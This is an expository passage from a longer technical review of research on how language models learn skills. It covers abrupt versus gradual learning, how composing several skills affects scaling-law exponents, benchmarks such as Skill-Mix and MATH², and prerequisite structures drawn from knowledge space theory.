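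Researchers have done fewer repeated runs of ordinary pretraining. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that training went much the same way in nearly all the runs. Individual predictions vary more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the seeds on 4,662 tokens. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the runs' predictions grew less alike while the loss kept falling. On infrequent tokens, the predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began.

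One would expect this if every run learns the common skills but each learns a different selection of rare ones. But gradual learning from a handful of examples would also vary more between runs, and Fehlauer and colleagues measured only how far the predicted probabilities differ, which cannot separate the two explanations.

### Changes inside the network

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in a network while its loss is flat. They trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and several graph problems. In six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell steeply.

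The standard method for adding two binary numbers needs a carry bit at each position. To find out whether the networks computed it, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes could predict the carries for the first few positions well before the loss fell, and did much worse on an untrained network. In breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance, they could predict the queue of points still to visit. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

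To find out whether the features matter, the researchers erased them from the activations:

| Task | Erased feature | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry | below 0.000000001 | 0.031 | below 0.000000001 |
| 16-bit addition | next bit of the first number | below 0.000000001 | below 0.000000001 | below 0.000000001 |
| 32-bit addition | next bit of the first number | below 0.000000001 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
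| Breadth-first search | queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the features clearly matter, but the losses in the third column come from networks that had already solved the task. The experiment therefore shows that finished networks use carries, but not that the carries present during the flat stretch later caused the loss to fall. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the best-trained networks represent the problem differently.

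Naidu and colleagues think the loss stays flat because a network needs all the parts of such a method before any of them helps much. Sparse parity, the problem that served as the proof of concept for discrete skills, may be an example. They cite a 2022 paper by Barak and colleagues, who found a measure of the network's weights that improves continuously during training on parity, even while the network is still guessing. The loss on a parity subtask can therefore drop suddenly even though the weights change gradually.

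Baherwani and colleagues went further and intervened in Pythia models. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens, and its attention pattern determines how much it takes from each earlier token. For several abilities, they took the last copy of a model saved before the jump in performance and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns of the first copy saved after the jump, leaving its parameters unchanged. This recovered most of the later copy's performance. The earlier copy had evidently learned most of what it needed already, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. It is less clear how suddenly these patterns formed, because the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

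Their results also complicate the idea that copying is a single skill. Performance on different prompts for the same copying task jumped at different times, although the important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as they would by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that some circuits do the copying, while others determine when to apply it and are learned at different rates. Average performance over many prompts would then improve gradually, even for this simple ability.

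Abruptness also depends on the length of the input. In one artificial problem, a transformer had to work out a hidden rule from rows of cells and predict the next row. Learning was smooth with short rows and increasingly abrupt with longer ones, although the rules worked the same way throughout. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the relevant cells, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. Naidu and colleagues trained networks to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and learning had separate slow and fast phases for longer lists but not for lists of 8 numbers. In these cases the jump comes from the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs, so one cannot classify the skill as discrete or gradual without specifying the conditions under which the network learns it.

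### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

If a token's loss is smooth because several skills improve it at different times, splitting that loss into parts might reveal the separate jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for this called POLCA. A training step moves the network's parameters in many directions at once. For each token and each direction, POLCA multiplies the slope of the token's loss by the distance moved and adds a correction for curvature. Suppose a step moves the parameters by 0.1 in one direction, where the slope is −2, and by 0.1 in another, where it is +1.5. Without the correction, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15, so the loss falls by only 0.05 overall. POLCA then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

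The researchers first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, since the network learns the hundreds and the units at different times. It did not isolate the digits that require a carry, which made up at most 51 percent of any group. In POLCA's purest group, 97 percent of the digits required a carry. The researchers also looked for groups with a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found one in 35.5 percent of POLCA's groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

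In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In the plotted examples, the loss along a single direction changes suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changes smoothly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues give good evidence for hidden structure, especially for carrying, but they go too far in concluding that a breakthrough suggests a concept that a model either knows or does not know, "with little middle ground". They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gently sloping curve has such a point. The 35.5 percent therefore measures how often changes come late, not how sharp they are. The parts can also cancel, as in the example above, so a jump along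 one direction need not be a jump in anything the model can do. Finally, comparing the purest groups favors their method, because it groups the tokens again for every direction and so has many more groups to choose from.

An older experiment, described in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), found hidden jumps without splitting the loss by direction. Researchers suppressed a syntactic attention structure in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In normal training, BERT's use of short and long word sequences seemed to improve all at once. With the structure suppressed, it improved in a series of jumps, starting with the longest sequences, while the validation loss declined smoothly. Part of this difference may be due to timing, because fewer copies of the model were saved around the normal jump. Still, the experiment shows that many small jumps can occur under one smooth loss curve in a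 real language model, at least under this intervention.

### What partial credit does to the scaling law

Partial credit means that a half-learned skill already reduces the loss. To see how this would affect the scaling law, let g(u) be the share of a skill's loss that remains after the model has met the skill u times. Skill k comes up about p_k T times in T steps (counting one prediction per step), so the reducible loss, in units of Δ, is

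L(T) − E = sum over k of p_k · g(p_k T)

If g drops from 1 to 0 at a threshold, the model is the original all-or-nothing one. If g falls gradually, many skills are partly learned at any time, as in the S-shaped curves of Nam and colleagues.

The exponent is the same in both cases, whatever the shape of g. Since p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1), the skill at rank 2k is rarer than the skill at rank k by a factor of 2^(α+1). When training runs 2^(α+1) times as long, the skill at rank 2k gets as far along as the skill at rank k was before. The same pattern of progress now covers twice as many skills, each used 2^(α+1) times less often, so the loss is 2 · 2^−(α+1) = 2^−α times what it was. The loss falls by a factor of 2^α whenever T grows by a factor of 2^(α+1), so it follows a power law in T with exponent α/(α+1).

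There is one exception, which appears when an integral replaces the sum:

L(T) − E ≈ C · T^(−α/(α+1)) · ∫ u^(−1/(α+1)) g(u) du

Here C is a constant and the integral runs from 0 to p_1 T. The integral normally converges as T grows, so the shape of g changes the height of the loss curve but not its slope. If g falls as u^−β, the integral converges only when β is greater than α/(α+1). With a smaller β, the slowly falling loss on the most common skills dominates the total, which then falls as T^−β.

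For α = 0.4 the dividing line is 0.286:

| Remaining loss g(u) | Extra practice needed to go from 90 to 10 percent of the loss | Exponent of the total loss | Total loss compared with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 1 to 0 at u = 1 | none | 0.286 | the same |
| e^−u | 22 times | 0.286 | 10 percent lower |
| 1/(1 + u) | 81 times | 0.286 | 15 percent higher |
| (1 + u)^−0.2 | about 144,000 times | 0.2 | ever higher as T grows |

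With α = 0.083, the value one would infer from the Pythia models using the quantization model, the tail of a skill's loss curve would have to fall more slowly than u^−0.077 to change the exponent. With a tail that slow, removing 90 percent of the skill's remaining loss takes more than ten trillion times as much practice.

The same calculation applies to data, with D examples in place of T steps. For model size, suppose a network has room for n skills, with n proportional to N, and the remaining loss on skill k depends only on k/n. Doubling n then moves the pattern to twice the rank, and the exponent stays at α unless the loss on the most used skills falls more slowly than n^−α. These results assume that skills differ only in how often they come up. The exponent changes if learning time is not proportional to 1/p_k, as in Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, which learned rare subtasks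 sooner than expected.

Hutter's memorizing program learns each feature in a single step, and for rare features its expected error is almost exactly the sum of p_k · e^(−p_k D). A second program that learned every feature gradually, with its error on each declining as e^(−p_k D), would have practically the same expected total error at every D. A total loss curve therefore cannot show whether skills are discrete. The two programs differ only in how error on a single skill changes. In the first, the skill is absent until it is learned all at once, while in the second, one could measure its progress and estimate when it will be good enough to use.

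## Tasks that need several skills at once

The simplest additive account assumes that each prediction depends on one skill. But to give the birth year of a novel's author, a language model has to recall who wrote the novel (skill A) and when that person was born (skill B). Suppose the loss on this question is 1 until the model has both skills, and then 0. Learning A leaves the loss unchanged if the model lacks B, but reduces it to 0 if the model already has B. The reduction from learning A therefore depends on B, so the loss is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each skill. Skills can also substitute for each other. If either of two methods is enough to add 48 and 27, learning the first removes the whole loss and learning the second removes none.

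A prediction that uses several skills, called polygenic, can still fit the additive model. If each skill rules out some wrong words, it multiplies the probability of the right one, and the logarithm in the loss turns these multiplications into additions. Additivity fails when a skill rules out nothing by itself. For example, storing hundreds of birth years doesn't improve the predictions of a model that can't identify whose birth year comes next.

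### The product rule

When any mistake ruins a task and errors in different steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation for answers of several tokens is one case of this product rule. A ten-step task succeeds only 11 percent of the time if each step succeeds 80 percent of the time. It succeeds 60 percent of the time at 95 percent per step, and 90 percent of the time at 99 percent per step.

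Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed the product rule as a partial explanation of emergence in generative models. They trained small image-generating diffusion models to draw a circle or a triangle in one of two colours and two sizes. The training images covered four of the eight combinations, and the hardest test was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two properties. The models got rough shapes and sizes right early in training but kept drawing in red, the more common colour. The summed score for the three properties rose fairly smoothly, but the product of the probabilities of getting each one right stayed low until the models learned to get the colour right, and then jumped.

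Okawa and colleagues also give a toy formula. Suppose a task needs m abilities, and at each training step the model has a chance p of acquiring each one it lacks. If it never forgets any, the chance that it has all of them after T steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^T)^m

With p = 0.01, the chance of having one given ability is 63 percent after 100 steps, 95 percent after 300 and 99 percent after 500. The chance of having all ten of ten abilities at those points is 1, 60 and 94 percent. The number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of abilities. Reaching a 90 percent chance takes about 230 steps for one ability, 450 for ten and 680 for a hundred.

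The score in the image experiment is defined as a product, so some of the jump comes from the choice of score, as with exact-match accuracy. The more informative result is that the model had largely acquired two of the abilities but could not combine all three until it acquired the third. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

A later benchmark allows a rough check on language models. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) extracts 114 skills from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and uses language models to write new questions that each require two of them. After human checking, 210 questions remained, under the name MATH². If a model's MATH score is its chance of applying one skill correctly, the product rule predicts that its score on the new questions will be the square:

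| Model | MATH score | Square of that score | MATH² score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.2% | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 18.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |

The fit is close for the first three models, but partly by luck. Many MATH problems already need more than one skill, and the human checkers favoured questions that models had got wrong and looked for ways to make questions harder. Stricter or more lenient checkers would have produced different scores. The last two models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and both scored above the square. They may catch some of their own mistakes, so that one bad step no longer ruins the answer.

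### Five skills per prediction

To see what this does to the scaling law, suppose that each prediction needs m skills, drawn independently according to the use frequencies p_k. The loss is E + Δ unless the model has all of them. Let t be the unlearned share of use, which is the sum of p_k over the skills that the model lacks. Each draw hits a learned skill with probability 1 − t, and all m draws do so with probability (1 − t)^m. The reducible loss is therefore

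L − E = Δ · (1 − (1 − t)^m)

The part in brackets is the failure rate. It expands to mt − ½m(m − 1)t² + …, and when t is small, the first term makes up nearly all of it. The failure rate is then about m times what it would be with one skill per prediction, and it falls with the same exponent α.

For language, t may never get that small. With α = 0.083, the value inferred from the Pythia models, a model that has learned the n most used skills still lacks a share t ≈ 0.954 · n^−0.083. After a million skills that is 0.303, and the failure rate for m = 5 is 1 − 0.697^5, or 0.84. After a billion skills t is 0.171 and the failure rate is 1 − 0.829^5, or 0.61. The apparent exponent over this range is log₁₀(0.836/0.608)/3, which is about 0.046. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

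| Skills learned | Failure rate with one skill per prediction | Failure rate with five | Apparent exponent since the row above, with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.54 | 0.98 | |
| A million | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.023 |
| A billion | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.046 |
| A trillion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.062 |
| A quadrillion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.071 |

The exponent is within 10% of α only once t falls to about 0.05, which takes nearly three quadrillion skills. In the parity experiments, where α was 0.4, a thousand skills would be enough. So the additive model's exponent is right in the limit, but it can be wrong by almost half over any range a developer could test. If predictions needed five skills each, a measured exponent of 0.083 between a million and a billion skills would imply an α of about 0.11.

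The curve also bends on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be a straight line. The loss falls more steeply as the model grows because each skill becomes more useful as the model acquires the others. At m = 5, learning the same rare skill reduces loss about five times as much in a model with a million skills as in one with a thousand. In practice, the bend would be hard to detect because changing the estimate of the floor E also bends the fitted curve.

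Independent draws are a strong assumption, since a sentence that needs one piece of chemistry probably needs others. If the skills that a prediction needs are always missing together, the failure rate is t and the effect disappears. If they are never missing together, the failure rate is mt. Every other pattern gives a rate between these two, provided each of the m skills follows the same use frequencies. Both limits fall as n^−α, so dependence between skills cannot change the final exponent either, only how long the loss takes to approach it.

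### Arora and Goyal's theory

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how fast the ability to combine skills should grow with scale. They divide text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and draw a graph that connects each piece to the skills needed to understand it. One of their examples is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Working out who feared violence takes skill at interpreting pronouns and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations.

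The theory measures a model's understanding with multiple-choice questions about each piece of text. The model's competence on a skill is the share of pieces requiring that skill for which it answers correctly. Its competence on a combination of skills is the same share among pieces that require all of them. A model can be partly competent at a skill, and the theory does not need a list of skills.

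The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the skills for each piece of text are drawn at random. The second is that a model's loss on the questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a tenth of all pieces. If skills are connected to pieces at random, these mistakes cannot make the model fail completely at many skills and leave the rest unaffected. When each piece requires eight skills, the basic theorem guarantees that at least 80 percent of skills have mistakes on at most 31 percent of their pieces. With sixteen skills per piece, the limit drops from 31 to 24 percent.

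The argument for single skills extends to pairs if the pieces are joined two by two. Each double piece requires sixteen skills, which can be treated as eight random pairs, and it contains a mistake up to twice as often as a single piece. A larger model with half the loss therefore has an error rate on double pieces no higher than the smaller model's on single pieces, so the smaller model's guarantee for single skills holds for the larger model on pairs.

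Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the reducible loss. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model ten times as large handles combinations of twice as many skills as well as the smaller model handled the original number. The product rule gives nearly the same result, since twenty steps with a 97.5 percent success rate each will all succeed about as often as ten steps at 95 percent. In Arora and Goyal's theory, the doubling holds even if mistakes are not independent.

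In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases in training text, to 10 trillion tokens, the model is good at combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, so the model cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

The theorem shows only that the guaranteed level of performance stays the same. The larger model's actual performance on pairs of skills could be better than the guarantee, or worse than the smaller model's performance on single skills. In some cases the theorem gives no valid bound, such as when the model makes mistakes on a tenth of the pieces of text and each piece uses only two skills.

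The link between text loss and the questions is also an assumption. Arora and Goyal prove that a suitable question exists for any word, but that question asks whether the next word belongs to one long list or another, which hardly tests comprehension. The premise already contains much of the conclusion about new combinations. If most combinations in the test text are new and the loss on that text keeps falling, the model must be handling new combinations, but the theory does not explain how.

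Because the theory relies on random draws, it also applies only to combinations that come from the same distribution as the training text and are no larger than the number of skills in a single piece. It does not cover an odd combination that a user might request. The factor of ten depends on the fitted scaling law, and would be in the thousands at the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia.

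### The cost of learning every pair

The calculation with five skills per prediction assumed that a model can combine any skills it has. At the other extreme, a model would have to learn each combination separately. With two skills per prediction, the pair of skills i and j has frequency p_i · p_j. The number of pairs whose ranks multiply to at most x grows roughly as x · ln x, only a little faster than x. The frequencies of the pairs, ranked from most to least used, therefore fall almost as steeply as those of the skills, and the exponent α is again unchanged in the limit, apart from logarithmic factors.

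The difference is large over ordinary ranges. With α = 0.083, if a model can combine any two skills it has learned, its failure rate falls from 0.51 after a million skills to 0.31 after a billion, an apparent exponent of 0.072. If it had to learn each pair separately, its failure rate would fall from 0.72 after a million pairs to 0.53 after a billion, an exponent of 0.044. How quickly loss falls therefore depends on whether having two skills is enough to combine them, which experimenters have tested directly.

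### Combining skills on request

The best-known early test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), picked random skills from a list of 101, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"), and a random topic such as sewing. A chatbot had to illustrate every chosen skill in a short text on the topic, using fewer sentences than skills. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of three attempts counted.

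GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 percent of pairs of skills, 68 percent of triples, and 52, 36 and 29 percent of combinations of four, five and six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53 percent on pairs to 8 percent on fours, and Llama-2-70B from 28 percent on pairs to 2 percent on triples. These models are long out of date, and the scores depend heavily on the grader. Llama-2-70B scored 90 percent on pairs when it graded itself. GPT-4's decline is still informative. If each skill succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, GPT-4 would have earned full marks on just over half of the combinations of six, even allowing for the three attempts, instead of 29 percent. Fitting more skills into a short text evidently adds difficulty beyond that of the separate skills.

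Yu and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4 could have seen the combinations in training. After they removed common skills and penalized answers that named a skill, GPT-4 still succeeded on 12 percent of combinations of five skills. They estimated that at most 7 percent of these combinations appear in a large public corpus, so more than a third of GPT-4's successes would be on new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they checked only for pairs of skills, and uses the public corpus in place of GPT-4's unpublished training data.

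A follow-up separated having skills from combining them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on texts that GPT-4 had written to illustrate one, two or three skills. The table shows how often it then earned full marks:

| Fine-tuning texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
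| Single skills | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Singles and pairs | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

The model succeeded 87 percent of the time on single skills, so the product rule predicts 76 percent on pairs, but it reached only 15 percent. It clearly had the individual skills but usually failed to combine them. Fine-tuning it on texts that combined two or three skills then improved its performance on combinations of four, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on texts that combined only literary and rhetorical skills also raised success on triples of other skills, such as logic and common sense, from 4 to 37 percent.

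The researchers conclude that the model learned a "meta-skill" of combining. This skill fits badly into an additive list because it is useful only with the others. It was less clearly separate in Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning on single skills alone raised success on pairs from 18 to 43 percent. Both models were small by current standards, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with different seeds.

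### Two facts in one step

In Skill-Mix, the model can plan its text as it writes. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) ran a stricter test in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, where models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. They gave each model ten worked examples and then asked questions such as what year a book's author was born. They counted only questions where the model got both steps right when asked separately. If having two skills were enough to combine them, the model would get all of these questions right.

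When Llama 3 models could do each step of a two-step question separately, they still failed the full question 72 percent of the time at 1 billion parameters and 39 percent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. OLMo 2 models failed 74 percent of the time at 1 billion and 49 percent at 32 billion. Across all 18 tasks, the share of questions where the 3-billion-parameter Llama model could do both steps separately did not correlate with the share where it could also combine them.

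Reasoning models failed less often. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers without reasoning first. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed 31 percent, against 41 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. Part of the advantage may come from writing down the intermediate result, which turns one prediction that needs two skills into two predictions that need one each. But the models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published the details of its models.

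Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the intermediate result inside the 3-billion-parameter model, using a method that translates its internal activations into words. They found the English opposite when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but they did not find the director's name when the task was to give a film director's birth year, even when the model answered correctly. The signal for the intermediate result was either strong or nearly absent in 82 percent of the examples. The method can miss information that the model represents in another form, but the result suggests that the model does some tasks with two logical steps in a single step. If so, the number m in the scaling calculation depends on the model as well as the task, since a model may store a common combination of skills as a single skill.

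### Skills trained separately

The most direct test is to add two skills to a model separately and then give it a task that needs both. Several groups have done this with soft prompts, which are blocks of learned numbers placed in the input where words would go. The model's parameters stay fixed. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained one block to shift the digits of a number and another to mark which digits are even. A model with half a billion parameters could use the two together without joint training. They found the same for two logical skills from Skill-Mix in a 3-billion-parameter model.

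*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much worse results on more pairs of skills. It covers models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, six operations on digits and six ways of editing a record. One pair is a left shift, which turns 26647378 into 66473782, and a swap of neighbouring digits, which turns that into 66747328. When one prompt combined both skills, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent on every model. When the researchers ran the skills separately, applying the second to the output of the first, average accuracy was between 88 and 100 percent. They also repeated Berthon and colleagues' test and found 44 to 90 percent accuracy in one order of the two skills but only about 13 percent in the other, so an average over both orders hides the low accuracy in one of them.

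In one experiment, researchers trained blocks alongside particular partner blocks, and median accuracy on the combined task reached 98 percent in one model and 95 percent in another. When they replaced each partner with a separately trained block that performed the same operation with at least 90 percent accuracy on its own, median accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The original and replacement partners were not interchangeable, even though they would count as the same skill in any test of single skills.

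How far this applies to skills learned in ordinary training is unclear. Soft prompts are sensitive to their position, and leaving a gap of 20 positions after a block disabled it in 63 of 66 cases. The same blocks usually worked well with operations that appeared alongside them in training. In ordinary training, skills develop together in shared parameters, so they have many chances to adapt to one another. The failures are good evidence that a skill can work perfectly alone without being reusable, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens in large models.

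*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that when a prompt is made of ordinary examples, a model's success depends on whether it recognizes that the task combines skills and matches each skill to the right step.

### Learning to combine by reinforcement

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can teach it to combine skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) tested a harder case, in which models practised two mathematical skills only separately. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.

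*Select and Improve* (2026) may help explain the difference. In its experiments, models had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without these examples it brought no gain, although the model could solve the separate problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The product rule suggests one reason these examples might matter. A model that gets each link right 30 percent of the time completes a chain of five about once in 400 attempts, so reinforcement learning has very few correct answers to reward.

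Training on combinations of skills also improves performance on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems. On chains of three problems, the smallest model scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. The largest scored 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing only the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

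Whether a model can combine skills depends partly on the structure of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of using arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations not seen in training. But among expressions with the same number of nested steps, they stayed unreliable on those nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). This expression uses the same operation as ((a − b) − c) − d, so a list of the operations a model has mastered would not predict which of the two it gets wrong.

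## Skills that must be learned before others

In the simplest additive model, when a language model learns a skill depends only on how often the skill is used, not on what else the language model already knows. Teachers, however, put addition before multiplication because pupils who cannot add have great trouble multiplying, not because addition comes up more often. If language models learn in a similar way, they would have to learn some skills before others, and frequency alone would not predict the order.

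### Which sets of skills are possible

Knowledge space theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, describes dependencies between skills by listing the sets of skills that a learner could have at one time. Suppose the skills are counting, adding, multiplying and naming the capital of Peru. If none depends on another, a learner can have any subset of them, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible states and 24 orders in which to learn all four. If adding requires counting and multiplying requires adding, a learner can have none of the number skills, only counting, counting and adding, or all three, each with or without the capital. That leaves 8 states and 4 orders. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) uses a structure of this form as an example.

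The relation "must be learned before" is a partial order. If counting must be learned before adding, and adding before multiplying, then counting must be learned before multiplying. No two skills can each have to be learned before the other. The order is partial because some pairs, such as adding and knowing the capital of Peru, can be learned in either order.

A partial order cannot express every dependency. Suppose skill d requires skill a and either b or c. A learner's state, meaning the set of skills they have, could then be {a, b, d} or {a, c, d}, but not {a, d}, the skills those two states share. Doignon and Falmagne give an example of this kind with 11 states. The closest partial order requires only a before d, so it wrongly allows {a, d} as a twelfth state. *Learning Sequences* (2008) identifies this as a flaw in ALEKS, a tutoring program that stored its prerequisites as a partial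 order. The same problem could arise with language models, which may learn the same skill by different routes.

Prerequisites can rule out most combinations of skills. In an example with ten algebra topics, Doignon and Falmagne allow only 34 of the 1,024 subsets. The program ALEKS uses allowed subsets like these to find topics a student could learn next. Students succeed in learning such a topic about 93 percent of the time, according to an estimate from hundreds of thousands of assessments. That rate alone does not show that the prerequisites are necessary, because students might also have learned some topics that the program held back.

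The quantization model is stricter than any of these structures. If a language model learns skills exactly from most to least used, four skills allow only one order and five states. Prerequisites can therefore only agree with that order or contradict it.

### Needed to perform or needed to learn

A skill is needed to perform a task if a model has to use it each time it does the task, but it is needed to learn the task if a model without it cannot learn the task in a reasonable time. A child who learns to read by sounding out letters may later recognize whole words at a glance, so sounding out was needed for learning but not for reading. Someone who works out the birth year of a novel's author has to know who wrote the novel and when that person was born, but could have learned those two facts in either order.

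Testing whether a model needs a component skill to perform a task requires a different experiment from testing whether it needs the skill to learn the task. For performance, researchers can disable the skill in a trained model and see whether the model fails at the task. For learning, they have to remove the skill from the training data and train again. Observing that a model learned the skill before the task, without either intervention, doesn't establish that it needed the skill for performance or for learning.

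### Taking the components out of the data

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran the second kind of experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an extended version of multitask sparse parity. In the original problem, exactly one control bit is 1. In the compositional version, several can be 1 at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits in the subtasks those control bits select. Suppose subtask 1 uses positions 1, 4 and 5, subtask 2 uses positions 2, 3 and 6, and the task bits are 101100. The answer is 0 for subtask 1 alone, 1 for subtask 2 alone, and 1 for the two together. The subtasks never share a position, so a network that computes the separate answers can combine them into the composite answer.

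The main experiment had four subtasks, each depending on four of 64 bits, and a composite task that combined all four and so depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of the five tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though composite examples made up only a fifth of the first group's data.

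The researchers changed the training data themselves, so the result shows that practice on the components caused the networks to learn the composite task. The size of the effect also makes sense, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64 but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four small parities, it only has to combine their four values.

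The result also contradicts the idea that frequency alone determines the order of learning. All five tasks were equally common in the mixed data, so under the original model, the network should have learned them at about the same time, but it learned the components first.

The four small parities may help because a network can compute them in its first hidden layer and combine them in its second. Networks with only one hidden layer cannot combine them this way. They learned more slowly, but 19 of 40 still learned the composite task from the mixed data. Michaud and colleagues infer that some of the benefit to learning does not come from using the components as building blocks to perform the task.

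They also describe the task as fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad range of text. Parity is an extreme case because finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve predictions, whereas in most text partial understanding does. The effect is therefore likely to be weaker in language models, though it could still be strong for skills such as long calculations, where one missing step makes the result wrong.

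### Help without necessity

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, looked for weaker dependencies in language models. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on a mixture of both needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. In one test, a model with 125 million parameters had to follow chains of statements such as "b is the opposite of y" and "y is the same as r". It learned the third link in 35.9 percent fewer steps when trained on the first three links than when trained on the third alone.

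They found a similar effect in ordinary text. They trained one model only on writing questions in Spanish, and another on equal parts of four tasks, writing and answering questions in both Spanish and English. The second model saw a quarter as many examples of Spanish question writing, but its loss on that task was 4.1 percent lower.

Practising a more complex skill can help a model learn a simpler one. In three-digit addition, a model learned the units digit of the sum in 32 percent fewer training steps when it also practised the tens digit. The units digit can be worked out without the tens digit, so the tens digit helped with learning but was not needed for performance. Practising either of two skills can also help a model learn the other, which a partial order does not allow.

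The dependencies researchers find between skills depend heavily on how they divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4 percent of the possible dependencies when they treated types of instruction as skills in one dataset, but 3.9 percent when they treated sources of legal text as skills in another. The datasets differed as well as the kinds of grouping, but the results show that researchers must decide what the skills are before they can count the dependencies between them.

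Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tested how earlier training affects a whole pretraining run. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logical derivations, replaced its vocabulary, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. It averaged 87.4 percent on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained without the logic. A third model, trained first on nested brackets and similar patterns, averaged 80.3 percent.

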